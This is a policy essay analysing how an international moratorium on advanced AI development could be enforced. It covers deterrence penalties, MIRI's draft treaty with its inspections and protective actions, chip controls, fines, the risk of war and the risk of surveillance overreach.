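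A country that broke the moratorium would gain whatever it could earn from better models than anyone else was allowed to build. AI companies' current revenue doesn't measure that gain, because most of the proposals would let companies go on selling the models they already have, and some companies may be spending more than they earn. Investors seem to expect better models to earn a great deal. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, twenty times its reported revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth.

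The military gain is impossible to quantify, but governments clearly think there is one. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips largely to keep them from foreign armed forces. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capabilities, which any military would want, or at least want to defend against.

Suppose that breaking a moratorium would gain a country $100 billion, a hypothetical but reasonable figure, and that other countries had a 50% chance of detecting the breach. In a simple model that ignores the government's fear that others would follow, only a penalty of at least $200 billion would deter it. If detection were certain, $100 billion would be enough. The fishing sanction that helped change Japan's position on whaling in the 1980s would have cost the country $1.8 billion, according to its own industry's estimate.

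Scher and colleagues would object that this counts the wrong things, because a superintelligence nobody can control would also kill the people who built it. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from defecting and would need little deterrence. The MIRI draft concedes that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Penalties would matter most against governments that did not come to share this fear, or that thought they could stop development just before it became dangerous.

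### Who could impose a cost

The countries that control the chip supply chain can already impose a strong penalty. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement. AI chips usually last only a few years, so an excluded country would fall further behind as its own wore out. But a refusal to sell takes time to hurt a country that already has plenty of chips, and it does nothing to the United States, whose companies design most of them. The threat may also weaken over time, as the American threat to Japan's fishing rights did when the United States had no more fish to withhold. An embargo would hurt China less if it could make more of its own chips.

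A new treaty body could investigate and judge breaches. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The executive council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council can also call for sanctions or require the country to give up its AI hardware.

These powers would be weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would be the council's only members at first, and it could order an inspection or a penalty only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. That rule is largely untested, because no member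 requested such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to monitor each other with their own intelligence services anyway. That would help detect breaches, but each country would have to punish the other by itself.

Penalties could also fall on companies. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Pearce is particularly concerned about a company that does forbidden work in a country with lax rules and then sells the results elsewhere. No national regulator can investigate a company's operations everywhere, so Pearce argues for some international oversight. Two of the ICC's rules might carry over. The court takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to handle it properly,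 and its members are legally required to help with arrests and evidence.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a less encouraging record. It has no police force, and several members have failed to arrest people it wanted. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, have never joined, and the United States has imposed sanctions on some of the court's judges. Pearce draws lessons from the ICC but accepts that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court.

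Fines look more practical. Pearce points to the EU's AI Act, which punishes the use of prohibited AI systems with fines of up to €35 million or, for large companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. At OpenAI's reported revenue, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion. A company acting against its government's wishes would take that seriously, but a government that had ordered the work could simply pay the fine.

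If milder measures fail, the MIRI draft allows what it calls protective actions. Members should normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage another country's AI development by hacking, seize its chips or destroy its AI hardware by military force. The target could be a member or a country that never joined. The attacker would need credible evidence and would have to keep the action proportionate, publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The executive council would review the attack but wouldn't have to approve it beforehand.

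A country leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and either hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it started dangerous work. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted the sanctions that followed and built its weapons anyway.

### A pause that only some observe

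A country that stops alone may give up its position and get little safety in return. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. If one country secures its systems and another doesn't, terrorists can use the second country's, and the first has weakened its industry for nothing. The usual reply, which is fair, is that this is a reason to verify compliance and include every country. But it also means a moratorium has to be nearly complete before it protects anyone from this kind of danger.

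Another worry is that stopping training doesn't stop the supply of chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while the compute available to it keeps growing. When the lab resumes, it passes through the later stages faster than it would have without the pause, making up some of the lost time. This can reduce risk, because the lab also spends less time at each dangerous stage. In one worked case, an early pause lowers total risk even if the lab learns nothing from it, while a pause that starts after about month 13 raises total risk. That result assumes that the risk of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. If risk grows faster than that, the catch-up could make even an early pause harmful.

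The MIRI draft would let the council cap chip production so that nobody can build up a large stock and then race ahead. That would probably work while the cap held, but it would add chip manufacturers to the industries with a reason to oppose the treaty.

### The risk of war

The most alarming objection is that enforcing the moratorium could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force against weapons programmes, citing the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They add that spelling out the rules makes both violations and misuse less likely. Members would also promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

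None of the countries in those examples had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and a promise not to retaliate would do little to prevent retaliation if the country under attack denied that it had broken the rules. Countries outside the treaty wouldn't have made the promise. The draft also justifies attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not extend it to a training run.

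Gaps in detection make the use of force riskier. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes it turned out not to have, even though UN inspectors had been working there. With so many AI chips unaccounted for, governments could easily make a similar mistake. The threat of force is therefore believable mainly against weaker countries, where it might deter a small project. Between the great powers, the main deterrent would be the prospect of the other side starting to race too.

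### The danger of the policing power itself

Governments could misuse the power to track chips, inspect training runs and question scientists. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the alternative is worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. They suggest keeping the inspectors' authority narrow, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

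This reply persuades only people who think superintelligence is fairly close. Someone who doubts that would be accepting a definite increase in surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. Sharing control between the American and Chinese governments would also do little to protect a researcher whom both wanted to silence.

Baker and colleagues propose more specific protections. Checks would cover only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt hobbyists and most universities. Inspectors would use methods that reveal as little as possible about a company's models. Several parties would have to approve any use of tools that can punish as well as detect, such as a device that shuts chips down remotely.

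The first of these protections conflicts with a long halt, because the limit in the MIRI draft is already as low as 16 chips and might have to fall further. If it fell to the level of home computers, Scher and colleagues write, monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. They would restrict research to avoid having to do this, which means monitoring scientists more closely so that other people's computers can stay private.
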